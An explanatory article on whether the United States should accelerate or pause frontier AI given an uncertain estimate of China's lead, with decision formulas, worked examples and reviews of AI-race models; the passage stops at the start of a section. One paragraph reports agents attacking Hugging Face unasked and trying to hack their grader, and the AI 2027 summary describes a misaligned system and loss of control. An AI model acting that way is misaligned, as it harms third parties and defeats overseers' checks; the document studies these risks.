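# Accelerating or pausing AI when a rival state's progress is uncertain

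## The choice and why the rival's position matters

A government deciding whether to accelerate or pause AI development can only estimate how far a rival state has progressed. In almost all of the literature, the government is the United States and the rival is China, because American companies build the strongest AI systems and Chinese companies build the nearest competitors. The choice became central to American politics in September 2026, when the heads of several of the largest American AI companies said publicly that their industry was moving too fast, and leading politicians answered that slowing down would let China win the race.

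The choice becomes hard when officials learn that one of the country's AI companies has systems that do much of the company's own research. Each generation of systems helps build the next, the intervals between generations shorten, and neither the company nor any outside evaluator can finish examining one system before its successor arrives. The government has four broad options. It can accelerate development, for instance by clearing obstacles to new data centres and power supply, leave the companies alone, limit how fast they raise the capability of their systems, or stop them altogether for a time.

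Parts of this situation already exist. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that within four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions had not sped up. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI models.

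### The terms of the problem

The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A company may hold a finished system for months before releasing it, so two countries' public products are an imperfect guide to the systems each one has.

The lead, or gap, is the time in months that the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If Chinese companies could do in March what American companies could do the previous September, the American lead in September was six months. Measuring in months lets a government compare the lead with the length of a slowdown, but a single figure cannot show that a country may be a year ahead in one skill and a few weeks ahead in another. Stefan Bauschard, a commentator on AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) which capabilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long, and how a small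 advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination.

The lead depends on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It shortens the time people have to check each system. It could also turn a small lead into a large one, because whoever has AI systems that are better at research gets the next generation sooner.

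Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. In Amodei's version, companies would take the time they need to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, but training and technical progress would not halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a definition closer to one a regulator could write down. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level come into being within a given jurisdiction. A pause is a complete, possibly temporary, stop to advancing capabilities. Holding a finished model back from release for extra testing is neither, because the developer's capabilities keep growing in the meantime.

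In this debate, a catastrophe is a disaster caused by an AI system that its developers cannot control, harming both the leader and the rival. Nothing of that size has happened, but an incident in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that it could. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

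This problem differs from most arms races because both countries share one of the dangers. If China builds the decisive system first, the United States loses and China gains, but if either country loses control of such a system, both lose. An American government that speeds up to keep China from building it first may make a loss of control more likely.

### How the lead limits a slowdown

Amodei's main claim about China is that democracies can pace AI development only within the lead that American companies hold over authoritarian states. If they slow by more than that lead, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party).

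Suppose both countries normally advance at the same speed, the American lead is L months, and American companies slow to a fraction s of their normal speed while Chinese companies keep to theirs. The lead then shrinks by 1 − s months every month and reaches zero after L / (1 − s) months. A six-month lead lasts twelve months at half speed and six months after a full stop. In both cases, the United States has delayed its own progress by six months when China catches up. Slowing gently rather than sharply postpones the date on which the lead runs out, but the total delay possible before then still equals the lead.

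Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. If so, a slowdown by American companies alone would add little more than half a year and use up their whole lead.

Amodei's plan therefore needs more than American restraint. It has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what others decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei also wants to keep the lead as large as possible, chiefly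 by limiting chip exports and protecting models from theft and copying, to give democracies what he calls "breathing room".

A columnist in The New Indian Express objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The objection has little force against export controls, which hold the rival back and leave the leader free to slow. It does have force against pushing American AI ahead faster, through recursive self-improvement among other things, because that widens the lead through the process that pacing is meant to restrain. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, notes that both methods are commonly listed as ways to widen the lead.

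Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. This leaves a gap in the current argument, because if no lead is large enough, the United States can never slow down, even if chip controls add three months to its lead.

The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that other analysts dispute. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would keep their speed if American ones slowed, since part of that speed comes from following them. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the real American edge is having about nine times as much compute, which a few months of slower research would leave in place. The limit also matters most for a long slowdown that one side undertakes alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't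 Make America Lose The Race With China*, the concrete safety rules on offer would set the US back by perhaps one or two per cent of the race, and most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one under a treaty that China would also sign.

### The argument in Washington in 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, and the heads of his main competitors backed him within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. Musk added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, that research itself was unlikely to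 slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would delay releases without slowing the growth of capabilities inside the companies. More than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies had gone further, signing an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied the next day on CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). ABC Color's *Líder del Congreso de EEUU rechaza freno a la IA* (2026) also has him saying that he had no objection if the companies themselves wanted to slow down, and telling NBC that AI needed meaningful regulation that did not smother American innovation. Johnson opposed a legal stop,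 but his reason applies equally to a voluntary one, because the lead shrinks at the same rate whether the companies slow down by law or by choice.

President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'*. He said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, presents this remark alongside Amodei's position.

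Before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had stated the administration's premise that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 9 September 2026). After the essay, he spoke to a House committee of seeking "the optimal growth rate" and warned against letting the large companies capture their regulators (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). In an interview some weeks later, he called the warnings exaggerated, said that executives who wanted a slowdown should slow down themselves, and described Chinese models as strong but weaker than American ones (El Balad, *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*, in Arabic).

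Amodei, Trump and Bessent agree that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead. They disagree about how dangerous AI itself is and how much of the lead a country can safely give up. Someone who thinks the danger of AI is a hoax has no reason to slow down, whatever the size of the lead, and so does not need an estimate of China's position. The estimate matters to people who take seriously both the danger of AI and the danger of losing the lead, because they have to judge how much of it can safely be given up. None of the officials said in their remarks how long the lead is.

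*US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a story from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who see both sides of the exchange, "slow down" and "don't stop," as ways to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will slow down, though each wants the others to. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese officials privately believe, but the story shows that China may not see an American slowdown as restraint if it comes with tighter export controls. Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow.

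By November, Trump had turned down new federal regulation in favour of a non-binding agreement with technology executives on independent auditors. He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, though The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first.

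### A committee facing the choice

The best-known depiction of officials making this decision is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and is also racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide what to do about OpenBrain's most capable system, Agent-4, which may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. DeepCent is close enough that any delay looks dangerous.

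The story has two endings. In one, the race goes on and people lose control of the AI. In the other, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down, brings in outside researchers and moves to designs whose reasoning humans can read. OpenBrain still finishes ahead. TBPN Digest (2025) summarises this ending as one in which China's system is less capable and also misaligned, and the United States strikes a bargain with China. The slowdown works because OpenBrain's lead turns out to be long enough. Writers can decide how far behind DeepCent is, but a real committee would have to judge this from an intelligence estimate and some public test results.

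The scenario also simplifies the American side. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant the group based on the industry at the start of 2026, puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. A committee that slowed only OpenBrain would then lose control of the frontier to another American company within weeks. A slowdown that uses up the lead over China therefore has to cover every American company near the frontier.

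### Two ways to misjudge the rival

A government uses its estimate of the rival's progress to judge how much delay the country can accept. Overestimating that progress therefore pushes it towards accelerating, while underestimating it pushes it towards pausing.

A government that believes its lead is three months when it is really twelve will reject a six-month slowdown as ruinous, and may accelerate, although it could have slowed down and still been half a year ahead. It runs a higher risk of catastrophe to avoid a danger that did not exist. Qian thinks much of Washington is now making this mistake. Tests over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as about to catch up, often citing its electricity supply or number of engineers. Qian considers these poor guides to frontier progress.

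The opposite error is to overestimate the lead. A government that believes it is twelve months ahead, but is only three months ahead, may pause its companies' AI development for a year. If the rival keeps its pace, it catches up after three months and is nine months ahead when the pause ends. The government has then lost its lead, and perhaps also much of the safety it hoped to gain, because the world's most capable systems now belong to a state whose precautions it does not control. Test results alone cannot rule out this error, because they cover only the systems the rival has chosen to show.

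## How an estimate of the lead turns into a decision

A government can weigh the two errors against each other only if it estimates how bad each would be. In the simplest case, one government makes a single choice, and the rival keeps its present speed whatever the leader does. Real rivals can change speed in response, but the simple case is enough to show which facts about the rival would change the choice.

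### The expected loss of a pause

Suppose the government pauses its companies' AI development for s months. If the lead is longer than s months, the leader is still ahead when development restarts, and the remaining danger comes from its own systems. If the lead is shorter, the rival goes past during the pause, and the danger depends on how the rival behaves. Multiplying the loss in each case by its probability and adding the two gives the expected loss:

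(1 − F(s)) · q(s) · C + F(s) · [q_R · C + (1 − q_R) · W]

F(s) is the probability the government assigns to the lead being shorter than a pause of s months. The estimate of the rival's position enters the formula only through F(s). Officials usually hear a single estimate, such as ChinaTalk's six to seven months, but the formula requires a probability for each possible lead.

The leader's own risk of catastrophe after the pause is q(s), and q(0) is the risk if it races. How far a pause lowers this risk depends on what people do with the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates an 18-month burst of progress that takes AI from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. The rival starts six months behind. If both countries race, the risk is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety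 work, the risk falls to 29 per cent, but if it uses all its compute to serve customers during the pause, the risk is still 71 per cent. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

A pause also carries safety risks, because existing systems stay in use and could do harm in any month. Whether safety research reduces risk enough to outweigh this depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In that paper's scenario, the strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows, and bringing it under the limit would take at least 17 months with all compute devoted to safety research. If the research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, this would take at least 34 months,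 longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all development.

q_R is the rival's risk of catastrophe if it overtakes. A rival that never paused would probably run a higher risk than a leader that did, though this too is a guess. C is the loss from a catastrophe, and W is the leader's loss if the rival builds the decisive system and keeps control of it, which the literature calls a safe win. Only the ratio of W to C affects the choice, so C can be set at 1. A W of 0.5 then means that the government would be indifferent between a safe win by the rival and a gamble with equal chances of catastrophe and a safe win of its own.

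Each extra month of pause lowers the leader's own risk and raises the chance that the rival gets past. At the best length, the two effects cancel out:

−q′(s) · C = [f(s) / (1 − F(s))] · [q_R · C + (1 − q_R) · W − q(s) · C]

The left side is the loss that one more month of safety work removes. On the right, f(s) is the rate at which F(s) rises, so the fraction is the chance that the rival draws level in the coming month if it has not done so already. The last bracket is the extra loss if that happens. The government should lengthen the pause while the left side is larger. It should also compare the resulting pause with not pausing at all, because the condition can hold at several pause lengths, some of which may be worse than racing.

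Gan's simulation gives a rough size for the left side. If the rival copies the leader's methods half as fast, the leader can pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and stay ahead. The extra three months lower the risk from 25 to 18 per cent, or about two points a month. If the rival would run a 75 per cent risk and W is 0.5, pausing for another month at that rate is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of catching up in that month is below about 3 per cent.

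### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. C is 1, W is 0.5 and q_R is 0.30, so the loss if the rival overtakes is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. Officials believe the lead is two months with probability p and eight months otherwise. They can race, leaving the risk at 0.20; pause for six weeks, cutting it to 0.17; or pause for six months, cutting it to 0.08.

| Choice | Loss if the lead is 2 months | Loss if the lead is 8 months | Expected loss |
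|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pause for 1.5 months | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pause for 6 months | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.57p |

The six-month pause beats racing if p, the chance of a two-month lead, is below about 0.21, and it beats the six-week pause if p is below about 0.16. A government that puts p at 0.1 should therefore take the six-month pause, and one that puts it at 0.2 should take the six-week pause.

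The average lead is a poor guide to this choice. If p is 0.25, the average lead is six and a half months, which is longer than the long pause, yet the long pause has an expected loss of 0.22 and is worse than racing. A government certain of a lead of six and a half months should take the long pause, which would have an expected loss of only 0.08. In the uncertain case, raising the upper possibility from 8 months to 14 would lift the average to 11 months without changing the ranking of the three options. It is therefore more useful for an intelligence agency to estimate how likely the lead is to be shorter than the pause under consideration.

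The six-week pause beats racing at every value of p, because both possible leads are longer than six weeks. If officials also think the rival might be less than six weeks behind, or already level, the short pause still beats racing as long as they put the chance of that below about 6 per cent.

### What better intelligence is worth

At p = 0.15, the best choice without further information is the six-month pause, with an expected loss of 0.1655. If officials could learn the true lead before choosing, they would take the short pause if the lead were two months and the long one if it were eight, for an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.08 = 0.0935. Knowing the true lead is worth 0.072, more than twice what the government gains by taking the short pause instead of racing.

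Intelligence is rarely certain, so suppose an agency's report on the lead is right four times in five. At p = 0.15, a report of a two-month lead raises p to 0.41, and the government switches to the short pause. A report of an eight-month lead lowers p to 0.04, and the government keeps to the long pause with more confidence. A report this accurate is worth 0.042.

The same report is worth nothing to a government that starts at p = 0.5. Even a reassuring report would lower p only to 0.20, still too high for the long pause, so the government would take the short pause either way. The report is also worthless at p = 0.02, where an alarming report would raise p only to about 0.08 and the long pause would remain the best choice. Information has value only if it could change the choice, and it is most valuable near the threshold of 0.16, where the government is almost indifferent between the two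 pauses.

The government might gain as much from studying the other unknowns. In Gan's scenario, a developer that must meet a limit on risk, but has only weak evidence about how productive safety research is, gives up 13 per cent of the value of its services to customers over five years. With evidence that the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the smallest loss under this kind of policy is about 4 per cent.

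### When the estimate stops mattering

The thresholds of 0.21 and 0.16 depend on the example's invented numbers. The table changes one or two of those numbers at a time and keeps the rest the same.

| Change to the example | Loss if the rival overtakes | Long pause beats racing if p is below | Long pause beats short pause if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| W = 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
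| W = 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| W = 3 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| q_R = 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| q_R = 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Long pause cuts risk only to 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| W = 0 and q_R = 0.15 | 0.15 | any p | any p |

The thresholds depend most on W, how bad a safe rival win would be compared with a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a safe Chinese win would be three times as bad as a catastrophe should take the long pause only if the chance of a two-month lead is below 4 per cent. No agency studying another country's hidden programmes could be that confident, so in practice this person should reject the long pause whatever the agency estimates. Someone who sees no loss in a safe rival win and expects the rival to be fairly careful should take the long pause whatever the lead is.

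The rival's carefulness matters less when W is high. With W at 0.5, a safe win by the rival is half as bad for the leader as a catastrophe, so raising q_R from 0.10 to 0.70 lowers the second threshold only from 0.19 to 0.12. If W is close to zero, q_R accounts for almost all of the leader's loss from a rival win.

The estimate also matters less when a long pause does little to reduce the risk. If six months of safety work left the risk at 0.17, the government would get the same protection from six weeks and would have no reason to risk the longer pause. The estimate matters less, too, when the danger is very large and a long pause would greatly reduce it. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under strict safety rules. If the six-month pause achieved that reduction and the rival ran the full 75 per cent risk,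 pausing would be better than racing for any p below about 0.74. A government with these views would have reason to pause even if it thought the rival was probably only two months behind.

The closest published model, in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar kind of threshold. Each of two states chooses between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by the other side is worth between 0 and 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose an amount that the model leaves open. The leader's advantage, which combines compute, research progress and the size of the economy, raises its chance of winning.

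Roussel and colleagues derive how bad a catastrophe must be for the leader to pause even though the rival races. In a version of the model where the loser gets nothing and small advantages count for a lot, the catastrophe must be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good if the two states are level. With an advantage of 0.2 on the model's scale, the figure drops to about 1.4, and with 0.3 the leader should pause however mild the catastrophe. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the figure for level states falls to about six. The model assumes that both states know the size of the advantage, but a real government has to guess it.

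### How bad a rival's win would be

W affects the answer more than any other term and is the hardest to support with evidence. Qian argues that people in Washington judge how large a lead is enough mainly by how threatened they feel, and much less by test results. In the formula, their disagreement is about W, and more accurate tests of Chinese models would not settle it.

The case for a high W is that a rival with the decisive system could dominate other countries and might never lose that position. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries will be able to shape the rules and norms that govern it. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and puts W above C. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

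Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such dominance might come about. Some analysts fear that a far more capable AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would take away the enemy's nuclear deterrent, and the enemy might then have to accept whatever terms the winner set. If that position lasted, every later generation would share the loss, which is the strongest reason for putting W anywhere near C.

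Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about these methods. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat them, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. RAND, a policy research organisation, describes the underlying economic disagreement. One view is that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, with rivals investing and imitating until an early lead erodes, and that only the speed is uncertain. The other view is that AI could let the leader entrench itself for good. W is small if the first view is right and may be very large if the second is.

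Bauschard calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks why so many people treat AI models as decisive while paying less attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Repression in China also does not show that its government seeks domination abroad, since a government can be brutal to its own citizens without trying to rule other countries. Transformer adds that many of the most vocal promoters of the race story gain from it through government contracts and looser regulation, and that the story may misread China's priorities. Their interests are a reason to check the story, but do not show that it is false.

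Much of this disagreement comes down to how powerful the technology will be. AI that could disarm a nuclear power would justify a high W, but it would also be much harder to control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. A government that raises W because it expects such powerful AI should therefore raise q(0) and q_R too. With W at 1, the long pause beats racing only if p is below 0.13 under the example's low risks, but the threshold rises to about 0.58 under the AI Futures Project's higher risks. The people most afraid of what a superintelligent rival could do to the United States thus have less reason to race than a high W alone would suggest.

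### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats being overtaken as a final defeat. In one run of Gan's model, a rival overtakes a leader that has paused for three years, but the leader restarts and reaches the last milestone first, because at the same level of capability the rival's research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Parrack makes a related argument, as he expects compute to turn increasingly into research speed as AI systems do more of the work. A leader with much more compute could therefore lose its lead by accident and win it back, so F(s) overstates the danger for such a leader.

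The formula also treats a leader that is one day ahead as fully safe from its rival. A six-month pause within an eight-month lead leaves two months of lead for any later emergency, so the timing of the pause matters as well as its length. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, but if the burst of progress takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time is almost 15 months in.

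A real government could watch the rival during a pause and restart when the gap closed. Gan sets out what this requires under an agreement, and the same condition applies to a country that pauses alone. It must be able to notice the rival's advance and restart in less time than the rival needs to catch up. For a government that could do this, the relevant probability would be the chance of missing the rival's approach, which is lower than F(s) if its intelligence is good.

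The rival's systems are also dangerous before they take the lead. In Gan's model, a 29 per cent risk remains after the leader pauses for 12 months, and 10 percentage points of it come from the rival. Even that figure assumes that the first country to finish makes the other's systems harmless. If the rival's programme instead runs to completion, the risk is 94 per cent with the pause and 99 per cent without it. A pause by one country then reduces the risk very little, and most of the danger comes from the other country's systems.

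The formula omits a drawback of pausing and a drawback of racing, so it overstates the case for each. Pausing would delay the benefits of AI, which Amodei believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Racing could raise the risk of war. According to Rendall and colleagues, states that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first, and an AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They doubt that either country would go to war merely to stop research by a nuclear power, but think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

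Finally, the formula uses a fixed speed for the rival. A rival that copies the leader may slow down when the leader does, which would make F(s) smaller. The rival's government is also making its own estimate, with its own view of how bad an American win would be, and may choose its speed based on what it expects the United States to do.

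## What race models say about knowing the rival's position

Economists and political scientists have built models in which each side chooses based on what it knows about the other. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Several of the models cover how much care a developer takes and leave out pausing, but the two are closely related because a developer that takes more care gives up speed. The models reach different conclusions about whether better knowledge of the rival makes a race safer, mainly because they make different assumptions about luck, hostility and the chance to react.

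### A race that the more capable side always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

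A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore has the same role as the ratio of W to C in the one-sided formula. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, so the model does not cover people who would rather see a disaster than a Chinese victory.

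The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can beat any rival that keeps all of its own. If μ is 5, most advantages in capability are too large to overcome by dropping precautions.

The model has three versions. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability.

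With full knowledge and two teams, a few lines of algebra give the leader's safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The follower has no reason to undercut as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means as long as s is no greater than Δ / e. The leader therefore chooses

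s = Δ / e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

A leader takes few precautions when its advantage is small and all of them when it is large. This resembles Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only within their lead. But when e is below 1, the leader can give up more performance than its lead, because the follower also fears the disaster and will cut its own safety only so far. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4.

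The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. This was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when, as the paper notes, organisations knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard the problem was. It does not describe companies that now publish test results for every new model.

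Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or to know both teams' capabilities depends on μ, the importance of capability, and e, the enmity between teams. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so a dangerous winner appears only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, a dangerous winner appears whenever the two are close, whether they are strong or weak. As μ rises, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Full knowledge is therefore more dangerous when capability matters a great deal.

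### Learning that the rival is close or far behind

In the second row of the table, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. A state with a capability of 1.6 knows that it is probably ahead, but not by how much. The model gives it a safety level of 0.84, so if it wins, the risk of disaster is 16 per cent.

Suppose a state with a capability of 1.6 learns that its rival's capability is 1.5. Its lead is only 0.1, so its safety falls to 0.11 and the risk rises to 89 per cent. If it learns instead that the rival's capability is 0.6, its lead is 1.0 and it can take every precaution, so the risk falls to zero. Good intelligence can therefore make the race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities in this example, it raises the risk from 30 to 38 per cent.

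Armstrong and colleagues compare knowing the rival's position with not knowing it. They do not examine a government with a wrong estimate, though their formulas can be applied to that case. If the rival's capability is 0.6 but officials believe it is 1.5, they accept an 89 per cent risk of disaster in a race they would have won with full precautions.

In this model, underestimating a rival is much less dangerous when the rival can see the leader's restraint. Suppose the rival's capability is 1.5 but the leader's officials believe it is 0.6, so they take full precautions and lose. If the rival expects the leader to race, it drops nearly all its own precautions, and the risk of disaster is about 99 per cent. If it can see that the leader is holding back, it can win with a safety level just below 0.9, and the risk is about 10 per cent.

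### How much a small advantage decides

In the model so far, the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a race that involves luck. Each of two states has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety, and the probability that state 1 wins is

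1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows, a small advantage in performance raises a state's chance of winning by more, and when m is infinite, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

If two states are exactly level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, it accepts ten percentage points of extra disaster risk if it wins. In return, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 57 per cent at m = 3, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 73 per cent at m = 10, so the temptation to cut corners grows with m. When the two states know each other's capability and enmity is 0.9, the model gives these risks of disaster.

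| Gap in capability | Risk at m = 3 | Risk at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 26% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 9% |

Discovering that the rival is level is three times as dangerous at m = 10 as at m = 3. Below an m of about 2.2, even level rivals take every precaution, because cutting safety gains them too little. At a gap of 1.0, the risk was zero in the earlier model but is 9 per cent here, because the weaker state can now win by luck. The weaker state is also less careful, and almost all of the risk comes from its victories. A government that is far ahead and takes full precautions is therefore still at risk from its rival's carelessness.

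Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public and private knowledge of capabilities across the range of m, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous when m is higher. This is because the two conditions differ in how quickly states become more careful as m falls and luck plays a larger part. Two states that know they are level add precautions quickly, because a small change in performance moves the odds most when they are level. A state that knows only its own capability expects a sizeable gap in one direction or the other, so it changes its behaviour slowly.

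Whether Washington should want each side to know the other's position therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the path becomes clear. They give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and researchers in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and the government spent heavily on building it.

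Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that believing hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous than necessary, since states cut corners when they think a small advantage is decisive (a high m). They wrote this in 2023 and cited experts who expected transformative AI to be decades away. If recursive self-improvement now makes a small advantage compound, m is higher than it looked then, and the case for mutual openness about capabilities is weaker. Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify.

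Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model in two ways that bear on the American and Chinese case. In one, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because a state that ends up losing may have run dangerous tests. Both states then take less care, since each gains only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In the other, some states mind a disaster less than others do, and the paper suggests this may be true of autocracies. A state that minds disasters a great deal takes less care against such a rival than against a state like itself.

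In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs. They also observe that leading AI companies invested in safety even though they had published their results for years, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues would not predict. A low m would explain this, but so would reputation, regulation or staff beliefs, all of which the model leaves out.

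### When a laggard gambles

Both of these models find that a close race is the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a close race can also be safer than an uneven one.

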